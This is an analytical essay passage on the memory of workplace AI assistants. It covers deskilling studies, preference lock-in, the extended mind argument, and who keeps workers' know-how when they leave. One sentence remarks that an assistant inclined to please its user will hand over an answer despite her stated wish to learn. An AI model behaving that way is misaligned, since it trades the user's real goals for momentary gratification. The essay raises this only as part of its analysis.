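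The evidence for office work comes mainly from surveys. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) reports a two-wave survey of knowledge workers by Subramanya and colleagues, in which heavier AI use was associated with greater dependence, and greater dependence with a stronger sense of losing skills. The survey recorded workers' perceptions of skill loss, not test results.

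Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a worker reporting critical thinking on a task fell by roughly half for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and rose by about 30 per cent for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. Trust in the AI may have made people think less, but an easy task could also produce both high confidence and little thought. The survey did not measure whether people had become worse at working without AI, and it did not ask about AI memory.

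#### Skills that learners never acquire

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence of harm for people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happened when people lost access to AI without warning. In the first experiment, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. They all then attempted three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent.

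That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the group working alone, but not those whom the AI had helped. In a second experiment with 585 people, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was introduced, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People in the AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

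Most of the harm in the second experiment was among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

| How people worked | Final problems solved alone (per cent) | Final problems skipped (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI group, mainly for answers (189 people) | 65 | 13 |
| AI group, for hints or clarification (82) | 76 | 5 |
| AI group, but did not use it (37) | 89 | 7 |
| No AI available (277) | 77 | 7 |

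These groups had performed about equally well before the AI became available. But the people who chose to ask for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, and payment did not depend on correct answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show a lasting effect on ability. The researchers varied access to AI and did not study memory.

Fan's review includes longer trials, which had conflicting results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school pupils, an ordinary GPT-4 assistant raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but the pupils then scored 17 per cent lower than others in an exam without it. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In Contractor and Reyes's trial with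 211 participants, however, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage when it was taken away. According to Fan, all three trials concern access to AI or the design of the assistant, not what it remembered.

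The newest results suggest that people learn less when the AI does the part of the work they were supposed to learn from. The results do not show that AI generally makes people less able. Memory could make it easier to hand over that part of the work, because a learner could request a finished report in five words. But a learner can also paste a whole assignment into an assistant without memory.

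#### When the assistant is wrong or away

A missing skill matters only when someone needs it. Oertel and colleagues studied such a situation in November 2026 with 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then inserted errors into the first two programs and into a ready-made version of the third. The participants, who had not known they would be tested, had to find the errors without AI.

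Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the program they had written alone, 80 per cent in the one they had produced with AI, and 66.9 per cent in the unfamiliar one. They said they recognised 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the AI-assisted code. Beforehand, 18 of 33 people had rated their understanding of their own program and the AI-assisted one equally, and three had rated the AI-assisted one higher.

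Using AI was still worthwhile on tasks this small. It saved about ten minutes of programming on average, although people then took half a minute longer to search for errors and missed more of them. In a large system that people have to maintain for years, the harm could outweigh the time saved. The experiment did not test such a system, or an assistant with memory between sessions.

The fourth premise does not always hold in practice. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer support agents, found that an assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. When software outages cut off the suggestions without warning, the agents were still more productive than they had been before using the assistant, so they seem to have learned from the suggestions. The outages were a natural removal test in a real workplace, although the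 agents lost suggestions rather than an assistant's memory of them.

The agents saw each suggestion and decided whether to send it, so they kept seeing examples of good replies. But a worker whose assistant has memory may receive a draft that handles a difficult client well without learning which facts about the client made the draft work.

The evidence supports a narrower argument than the one with four premises. AI can prevent learners from acquiring a skill if it does the work for them, and it may weaken some skills in experienced people. It is a reasonable guess that memory adds to either effect. No field trial has yet compared employees who have memory on with employees who have it off. Such a trial could test the guess if the employer then took the assistant away from both groups and compared their work.

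### The case for offloading

Some dependence is a sensible division of labour. An account manager who can't repair her own laptop depends on the IT department, and no one expects her to learn how. One of the graduate students in Oh and colleagues' study used the four days without AI to decide which skills mattered. She concluded that learning to code without help was not worth her time, because she was a researcher and not a developer. Similarly, a worker who lets an assistant remember 40 clients' preferred file formats gives up no skill she would want to practise.

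Offloading can also free attention for harder work. In Lee and colleagues' survey, workers reported that AI reduced the effort of recalling information in 72 per cent of the relevant examples, and the effort of evaluating it in 55 per cent. Part of the effort moved to checking the AI's answers and fitting them into the task. But employers often decide how the saved time is used. One sales representative who used AI to meet a daily quota said this did not leave "much room to ponder over the result". Such a worker will probably use any time the assistant's memory saves to contact more customers.

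The most interesting objection to the argument is that an assistant could use its memory to build the user's skill. Suppose the account manager tells her assistant that she wants to get better at pricing renewals. It could then ask for her price before offering its own. In September it could remind her of a mistake she made in March and give her a similar case to try. An assistant that forgets every conversation cannot space out practice like this, and a human mentor may not have the time.

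Experiments support parts of this idea, though none involved an assistant that remembers a worker's learning goals. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a second version of the assistant, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and the pupils who used it did not do detectably worse than others in the exam. In another trial that Fan reviews, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. The participants improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. They did the work themselves and the AI commented on it, as the account manager would want.

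Reminders may not completely change how people use an assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make learners think about how they were using one. With or without the feedback, about two-thirds used the assistant at least once, and just under four in ten asked for at least one complete answer. The feedback mainly made learners less likely to keep asking for complete answers. That is still useful, because those who requested more answers did worse afterwards on their own.

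Even if an account manager has told her assistant that she wants to learn pricing, she will just want the price when an offer is due at five o'clock. An assistant that tends to please its user will give it to her. She may also hesitate to record what she can't do in a memory that her employer can search. A learning goal therefore works best if she can pause it for urgent work and her employer has agreed not to use it in reviews.

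### A novice and the author of the procedure

How much a worker loses when her assistant's memory disappears depends heavily on what she knew before she started using it. Suppose a senior analyst wrote the procedure for a company's monthly sales report. One step is to subtract refunds from each region's sales before adding the regions together. A new analyst pasted the procedure into her assistant in her first week. Both analysts' assistants now remember the procedure, and either analyst can produce the report by asking for it.

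| What happens | New analyst | Senior analyst who wrote the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The memory disappears but a written copy exists | Follows the copy, slowly | Hardly notices |
| The memory disappears and there is no copy | Can't produce the report | Rebuilds the procedure, perhaps without a rare exception |
| One region starts sending figures with refunds already subtracted | Probably misses that the assistant subtracts them twice | Probably catches it, if she still looks at the figures |
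| The assistant has produced the report for two years | Has never learned why the steps are there | May have forgotten some of them |

The new analyst has depended on the assistant's memory since her first report, but she has not been deskilled, because she never had the skill. The senior analyst has the skill and is safe at first, but her risk of losing it grows each month that she sends the report without reading it. The removal test would show a difference between them on the first day, but it would have to be repeated to show the senior analyst's decline.

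Oertel and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the size of the first difference. The senior analyst is like someone checking her own program, and the new analyst is closer to someone checking an unfamiliar one. After adjusting for the task, experience and similar factors, the researchers estimated that participants needed 32.5 seconds to find each error in their own code and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code. But participants checked their own code the same day they wrote it, so the experiment can't show how much of an author's advantage remains after two years.

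A manager who looks only at output may see no difference. In *Generative AI at Work*, less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI could narrow the gap between agents. But the AI disrupted top performers, who took longer to respond in the later stages of a chat. Dependence probably doesn't explain this, because they used the AI less than other agents and were more sceptical of it. Neither study varied the assistant's memory. But if an assistant makes the new analyst's report look as good as the senior analyst's, her manager may not find out that she can't explain it until the region changes its figures.

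The remedy takes fairly little effort. The company should keep the procedure, with the reason for each step, in a document outside the assistant. Once a quarter, the new analyst could build the report from the raw figures with the assistant's memory switched off, then compare her report with the assistant's version. The senior analyst should occasionally do the same. Both should know the date in advance, because in experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, offloading barely reduced recall among people who expected a test.

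## Workers' autonomy and the know-how left with the employer

Autonomy at work has three parts: forming one's own judgements, deciding how to do one's work, and being able to leave on fair terms. An assistant's memory can support or restrict each of them. For example, an account manager who could do her job well without the assistant may still have less say over her work than before. The assistant's notes can influence what she concludes and how she works, and her employer keeps them when she resigns.

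### Her judgements and her methods

An assistant's memory supports a worker's judgement when it reminds her of her own reasons. Suppose an account manager refused a client a discount in March because the client's real concern was getting its budget approved. By September, when she has a similar deal to close, she has forgotten this. If the assistant reminds her of the decision and the reason, she can check whether the reason still applies. If it only drafts another offer without a discount, she gets the conclusion without the reason behind it.

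*Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may accept AI output without evaluating it because it is fluent and plausible. The warning concerns AI in general, but workers are probably even more likely to accept a draft that also agrees with their own earlier views.

Memory also lets a worker keep her own methods. An assistant that has learned the steps she takes to prepare a renewal, and their order, can follow them instead of a generic template. But an employer can store approved procedures in the assistant, which staff may then feel obliged to follow.

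For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation had become the starting point and that, if you disagree, "you have to explain yourself to the team". Doctors in the study also received recommendations, but they made the final decision, and overriding the software was a normal part of their job. The difference came largely from what each workplace expected. The study did not examine memory, and several of the systems were schedulers or loan-approval software, not assistants. Still, it suggests that employers can protect some of their workers' autonomy by not requiring them to justify departing from a procedure the assistant remembers.

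### Preferences that outlast their purpose

In *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, Sarah O'Connor (2026) describes an Anthropic employee whose name appeared in a document about company merchandise. Months later, AI agents were still sending the employee requests for T-shirts and mugs, even though their job had changed.

The employee could see that something was wrong because the requests kept arriving, but an outdated preference is harder to notice. A note that names a buyer becomes false when he stops signing contracts, whereas "prefers one-page memos" goes out of date without any such event. The account manager may have moved on to complex bids that need four pages, and the assistant will keep giving her one. This is preference lock-in, in which a preference from earlier work keeps shaping new work that it no longer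 suits.

An assistant that learns from her reactions could make the problem worse. Suppose that 70 of her next 100 memos should be one page long and 30 should be longer. The assistant drafts all of them at one page, and because she is busy, she asks for a longer version only 10 times. Her reactions then suggest that she wants one page 90 per cent of the time, when the right figure is 70 per cent, so some of the evidence for the assistant's note comes from its own choice to draft every memo at one page.

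Expiry dates would help, as would occasionally asking the user whether the preference still holds. An easier remedy is to store the reason with the preference. If the note reads "one page for the sales director, who reads memos on her phone", both the model and the account manager can infer that the preference does not apply to a bid for a client.

### How a correction becomes a company's AI

Memory could help the account manager leave on fair terms by giving her a record of her projects for a CV or a handover. But once she has taught an assistant to work as she does, some of her judgement also stays behind in software that her employer controls. Until now, workers have taken their judgement with them, in their heads and sometimes in private notebooks.

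In *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (November 2026), Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues define expertise capture as the absorption of a worker's applied knowledge into AI resources that the employer or vendor controls. The paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiment. On their account, capture requires a worker to contribute some judgement, a system to keep it in usable form, and the organisation to hold it after the worker stops taking part. A note in an assistant's memory can be enough, even if nobody trains a model on it.

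Workers contribute know-how in forms such as written instructions, chosen examples, corrections, rankings and the steps they follow. An instruction such as "find out who signs before discussing price" states a rule that anyone can read. A worker's choices can also reveal a rule she has never put into words. If she rejects 40 drafts that open with a discount, the record of rejections shows how she negotiates.

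Most of the know-how that workers leave with an employer's AI assistant starts out as text that an application can give to a model: prompts, templates, document collections, memories and logs. People can usually open these and pick out single items. If the company then trains a model on them, the know-how becomes small changes spread across the model's parameters, and nobody can find it there as a separate item.

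Ekelhart and colleagues follow one contribution through this process. An assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer in difficulty, and a support worker replaces it with one offering an approved hardship exception, perhaps extra time to pay. The table shows what could happen next.

| Step | What the company now has | What it would take to withdraw her contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs the draft, her reply and her name | A record of one correction | Deleting the record and every copy |
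| A quality team reviews her reply and approves it | A model answer for similar cases | Tracing the answer back to her, then deleting it |
| The system indexes the answer by meaning | An entry that other workers' requests can retrieve | Deleting the entry as well |
| The company pairs the poor draft with her reply | A training example that favours the second over the first | Deleting the pair before training |
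| The company trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on many such pairs | A model more likely to offer the exception | Deleting the whole adapter, or training it again without her pair |
| The company builds the adapter into a new assistant | A successor with the same tendency | Finding and changing the successor too |

Copying a worker's logs keeps her words intact but makes it harder to know where they all are. Summarising them mixes her judgement with the client's details, company procedure and the system's guesses. If the company trains a model on the logs, it may know that she contributed but can only estimate how much she affected the model. Deleting the logs after 90 days does not change a model already trained on them. Methods for making a model unlearn something can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to verify that they have worked.

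The example combines techniques that researchers have tested separately, and Ekelhart and colleagues do not document a company that took every step with one worker's correction. Ordinary assistant memory corresponds to the early steps. The later steps happen only if someone decides to train a model, and most vendors' assistants do not automatically train on business customers' conversations.

It is also unclear how much of the hardship exception belonged to the worker. Someone else had approved it, and the company paid for it. She contributed by recognising that this customer needed it, which is the part of the job least likely to be explained in a written policy.

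### Spreading the best agents' know-how

*Generative AI at Work*, the study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, shows that a company can put this kind of know-how to use. The agents worked for a large American software firm, mostly from the Philippines, and helped small businesses with technical problems. In late 2020 and early 2021, the firm gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the firm's past chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers.

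Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 per cent more. With the assistant, agents who had been in the job for two months did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

The researchers also measured how similar the weakest and strongest agents' chats were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it, apparently because weaker agents began to write more like the strong ones. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", since customers may also have changed what they asked about.

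These results are consistent with the assistant passing on the best agents' know-how, but they do not separate that effect from other possible causes. Nobody compared the assistant with one trained without the top performers' chats, and any tool that suggested fluent replies and found the right manual might have helped beginners. Agents received the assistant at different times, mostly not at random, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The study examined an assistant trained on past chats and did not vary what it remembered about the person using it.

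The top performers supplied many of the examples but gained the least. They followed the suggestions more over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. As a result, the company could have fewer new solutions from which to train the next version. This would be preference lock-in across a whole company, because everyone would keep learning from the experts' old answers.

The study has no data on pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's earnings. They also said that firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. A top agent could therefore help train the assistant and then face a harder target because her colleagues had caught up. The researchers suggest that firms may need to pay people for the training data they produce as well as for the customers they help.

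### If the notebook is part of her mind

One argument from philosophy would make the departing worker's loss more serious than the loss of a tool. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

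Applied to the account manager, the argument would run as follows:

1. If something outside the head does what memory does inside it, it is part of the person's mind.
2. A reliable notebook can do this.
3. Her assistant's memory does it for her.
4. An employer that takes away part of a worker's mind wrongs her.
5. Her employer therefore wrongs her if it keeps the assistant's memory when she leaves.

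Philosophers disagree about whether anything outside the head can belong to the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, which holds that people think with the help of their surroundings but that those surroundings are not part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers reply that an opponent must find a relevant difference between Otto and Inga other than location, because whether location matters is the point in dispute. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers their claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than their claim that a calculator can be part of someone's thinking. The account manager's case depends on the claim about beliefs, since she leaves behind mostly stored information.

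Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or very drunk either, and we don't say that her beliefs disappear. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook's contents among Otto's beliefs because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can find the information easily, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

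The claim about the assistant's memory is the weakest part of the argument. Otto can open his notebook at any page, but an assistant selects which notes to show the account manager and may leave some out. Her employer can also switch the memory off. The assistant can save notes without being asked, so she may never have accepted some of them. Otto also trusts his notebook without question. The assistant is less like the notebook if the account manager calibrates her trust by checking what it remembers before relying on it.

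A set of instructions that she wrote herself and uses every day comes much closer to meeting the notebook's conditions. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, also find that these conditions fit poorly with technology that learns about people in the background, such as a smart home. They look for another way to apply the theory to such systems, so an assistant's memory that fails the conditions may still count as part of the worker's mind.

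Even if the assistant's memory were part of a worker's mind, she would not necessarily have a right to keep it. Clark and Chalmers say only that interfering with someone's surroundings may "in some cases" matter as much as interfering with the person. They also suggest that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary, but a company may surely reassign a secretary without doing violence to the manager who relied on him. Otto, the man in their example who uses a notebook as his memory, has a simpler claim to it because he owns it, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out.

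When the account manager leaves, she may lose only a convenience. But if she no longer remembers why she handled some clients differently, she loses knowledge that she has to work out again. In either case, her employer can keep using what she left behind. She can object that workers used to take their private notes with them and that the company changed this without asking her. This objection doesn't require her to prove that the database is part of her mind.

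### What the employer can fairly claim

The employer paid for her time and the assistant. The employer also gave her the clients, colleagues and training she learned from, so she cannot claim all of the know-how as her own. When she negotiated the renewal, the employer took the risk that the client would leave.

The employer's duty of confidentiality to clients is an even stronger reason for it to keep some notes. A departing worker who could export everything the assistant remembered would take other people's secrets along with her own methods. A client that received a 15 per cent discount, for example, did not agree to let her take its prices to a competitor.

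The company also needs to keep serving that client. As O'Connor points out, knowledge held only in people's heads can become distorted or disappear when they leave, and a searchable record could be especially useful to new staff. If the account manager's replacement didn't know about the discount, the client would have to explain its own contract. O'Connor also warns that a company may hand a good deal of power to an AI system it does not own.

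These reasons are strongest for facts about clients and weakest for the account manager's personal preferences. Her judgement is a difficult case. The company paid her to use it on the company's clients. Whether it also paid for an assistant that applies her methods after she leaves depends on what they agreed, and they may have signed the contract before either could imagine such an assistant.

Employers have long kept workers' know-how by writing manuals and asking experienced staff to train newcomers, and few people think a departing worker should be able to withdraw what she taught a colleague. But a worker usually knows when she is training someone and can choose what to explain, whereas an assistant can collect her corrections while she is trying to finish something else. If the assistant imitated her recognisable style after she left, clients might also think that she still stood behind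 its advice.

### Whether workers agree to share

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals are less willing to share their know-how with AI than with people. They recruited 61 full-time workers in sales, marketing, human resources and management, and gave each a simulated task from their field. The salespeople, for example, had to handle a client who wanted a larger renewal discount than they could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their answers into a reusable guide, which participants could correct.

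The researchers then asked whether an organisation could reuse this material. They had randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, in which either AI systems or human professionals would use it. In the AI group, 23 of 30 people agreed, compared with 30 of 31 in the other group.

The difference was barely statistically significant, and would have missed the usual threshold if one more person in the AI group had said yes. The participants also had little at stake, since they had produced the material in about an hour for strangers, not over several years for an employer that could replace them. Workers with more to lose might refuse more often, or might not feel free to refuse at all. More than three-quarters of the AI group agreed, so the result does not show that workers generally oppose such use.

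Their reasons are more informative than the exact percentages. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them and more control over how others would interpret it. Five of them worried about being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They also said more strongly that receiving credit and being able to correct or withdraw their contribution would make them more willing to share. Some wanted to remain anonymous, so an employer should not assume that credit means publishing a name.

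A larger experiment suggests that people share less once they understand how their data can be used. In one version of *Labor as Capital*, a working paper by three economists, the researchers showed half of 971 online participants a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work. The rest saw a similar video without that information. All of them could then earn $10 by letting someone use their past survey answers to train AI. Of those told about the training, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others, according to *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Survey answers are not professional know-how, but many participants earned money from surveys, so the AI might have competed with them for paid work.

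An employer that collects know-how without offering anything in return may therefore get less of it. The account manager could keep her best negotiating advice out of the assistant, which would leave her colleagues worse off and make her own drafts worse.

### What she could take with her

#### Exporting memories

When Anthropic brought memory to business customers, VentureBeat reported that users could download Claude's memories project by project and move them to other assistants, such as ChatGPT. Importing memories into Claude was still experimental, and Claude could drop personal details unrelated to work.

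An export helps someone who changes assistants or wants a copy of her own instructions. It is less useful to someone who changes employers. She has to make the copy while she still has access, and she may not be allowed to take it if it contains clients' details. Even if she takes a copy, her employer still has the original. She also cannot export what a model has learned from her corrections, because that no longer exists as separate text.

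European law adds little protection for workers. The GDPR's right to data portability lets people obtain personal data in a reusable form, but only data that they provided themselves. Ekelhart and colleagues note that it leaves out what a system has inferred. The right also applies only when an organisation relies on consent or a contract to process the data, and an employer will usually rely on its legitimate interests instead.

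#### Separate memories for the worker and the company

Exports would cause fewer problems if assistants kept personal and company memories apart from the start. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest keeping a worker's prompts, preferences and general lessons in a store that she controls or governs jointly with her employer. Project facts and clients' material would stay in the company's store.

The difficulty is that a single note often contains both. Suppose the assistant remembers that a named client "accepted a longer contract instead of a lower price because its finance director needed to show savings by December". The assistant could split this into a general lesson and a case:

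- The lesson, which she could take, is to offer a longer contract when a buyer needs to show savings soon.
- The case, which would stay, contains the client's name, its terms and the finance director's deadline.

Ekelhart and colleagues recommend splitting notes in this way when the system writes them, but say that nobody yet knows whether software can do it reliably. Removing too much detail makes the lesson too vague to use, while removing too little may let someone who knows the industry recognise the client. A person would have to check the doubtful cases.

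Calling a separate store personal would change very little if an administrator could search and delete its contents like any other company data.

#### A procedure for leaving

An exit procedure would decide what happens to each kind of material before the worker's account closes. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that the system record, from the beginning, who contributed an item, where it came from, how confidential it is and what the company later made from it. When someone leaves, the company could use these records to list her contributions, export or delete what the parties have agreed on, and check the result. For the account manager, a fair division might look like this:

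| What the assistant or company has | What happens when she leaves |
|---|---|
| Her preferences and the instructions she wrote | She takes a copy, without clients' details; the company deletes her preferences and keeps instructions that the team needs |
| The note about her medical treatment | The company deletes it |
| The client's discount and contract dates | They stay, and her replacement can see them |
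| Her lessons about negotiating renewals | She takes the general lessons; the company may keep them too |
| A model trained partly on her corrections | It stays, and the company records that it cannot separate her part |

The worker and the company can both keep the negotiating lessons, because one can use know-how without depriving the other of it. A rule requiring the company to discard everything she had taught it would harm her colleagues without giving her anything she could use.

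Current products offer only parts of such a procedure, and adding one after years of untracked copying would be much harder. The procedure's record of every correction she made would help her claim her contributions, but it would also give her employer a detailed account of how she works. The company would need to bar managers from using that record to rate her.

No technical method can settle how much workers deserve when a company trains AI on their work data. In an earlier draft of *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) found that 70 per cent of the workers they had told about AI training wanted the right to sell their own work data. Their economic model suggests that workers who sell individually could get little for it. Suppose two account managers know the same things about renewals, and an AI trained on either one's records would earn the company £100,000. If each bargains alone,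 neither can ask for much, because the company can use the other's records. If they bargain together, the company can't use either set of records without their agreement, so they can negotiate a share of the £100,000.

The model assumes that workers' knowledge overlaps and that they can stay united when bargaining as a group. An expert with unique knowledge could do well bargaining alone, and might resent sharing the proceeds equally. For most staff, though, a collective agreement covering pay for training data and the terms of leaving would probably achieve more than an export button.
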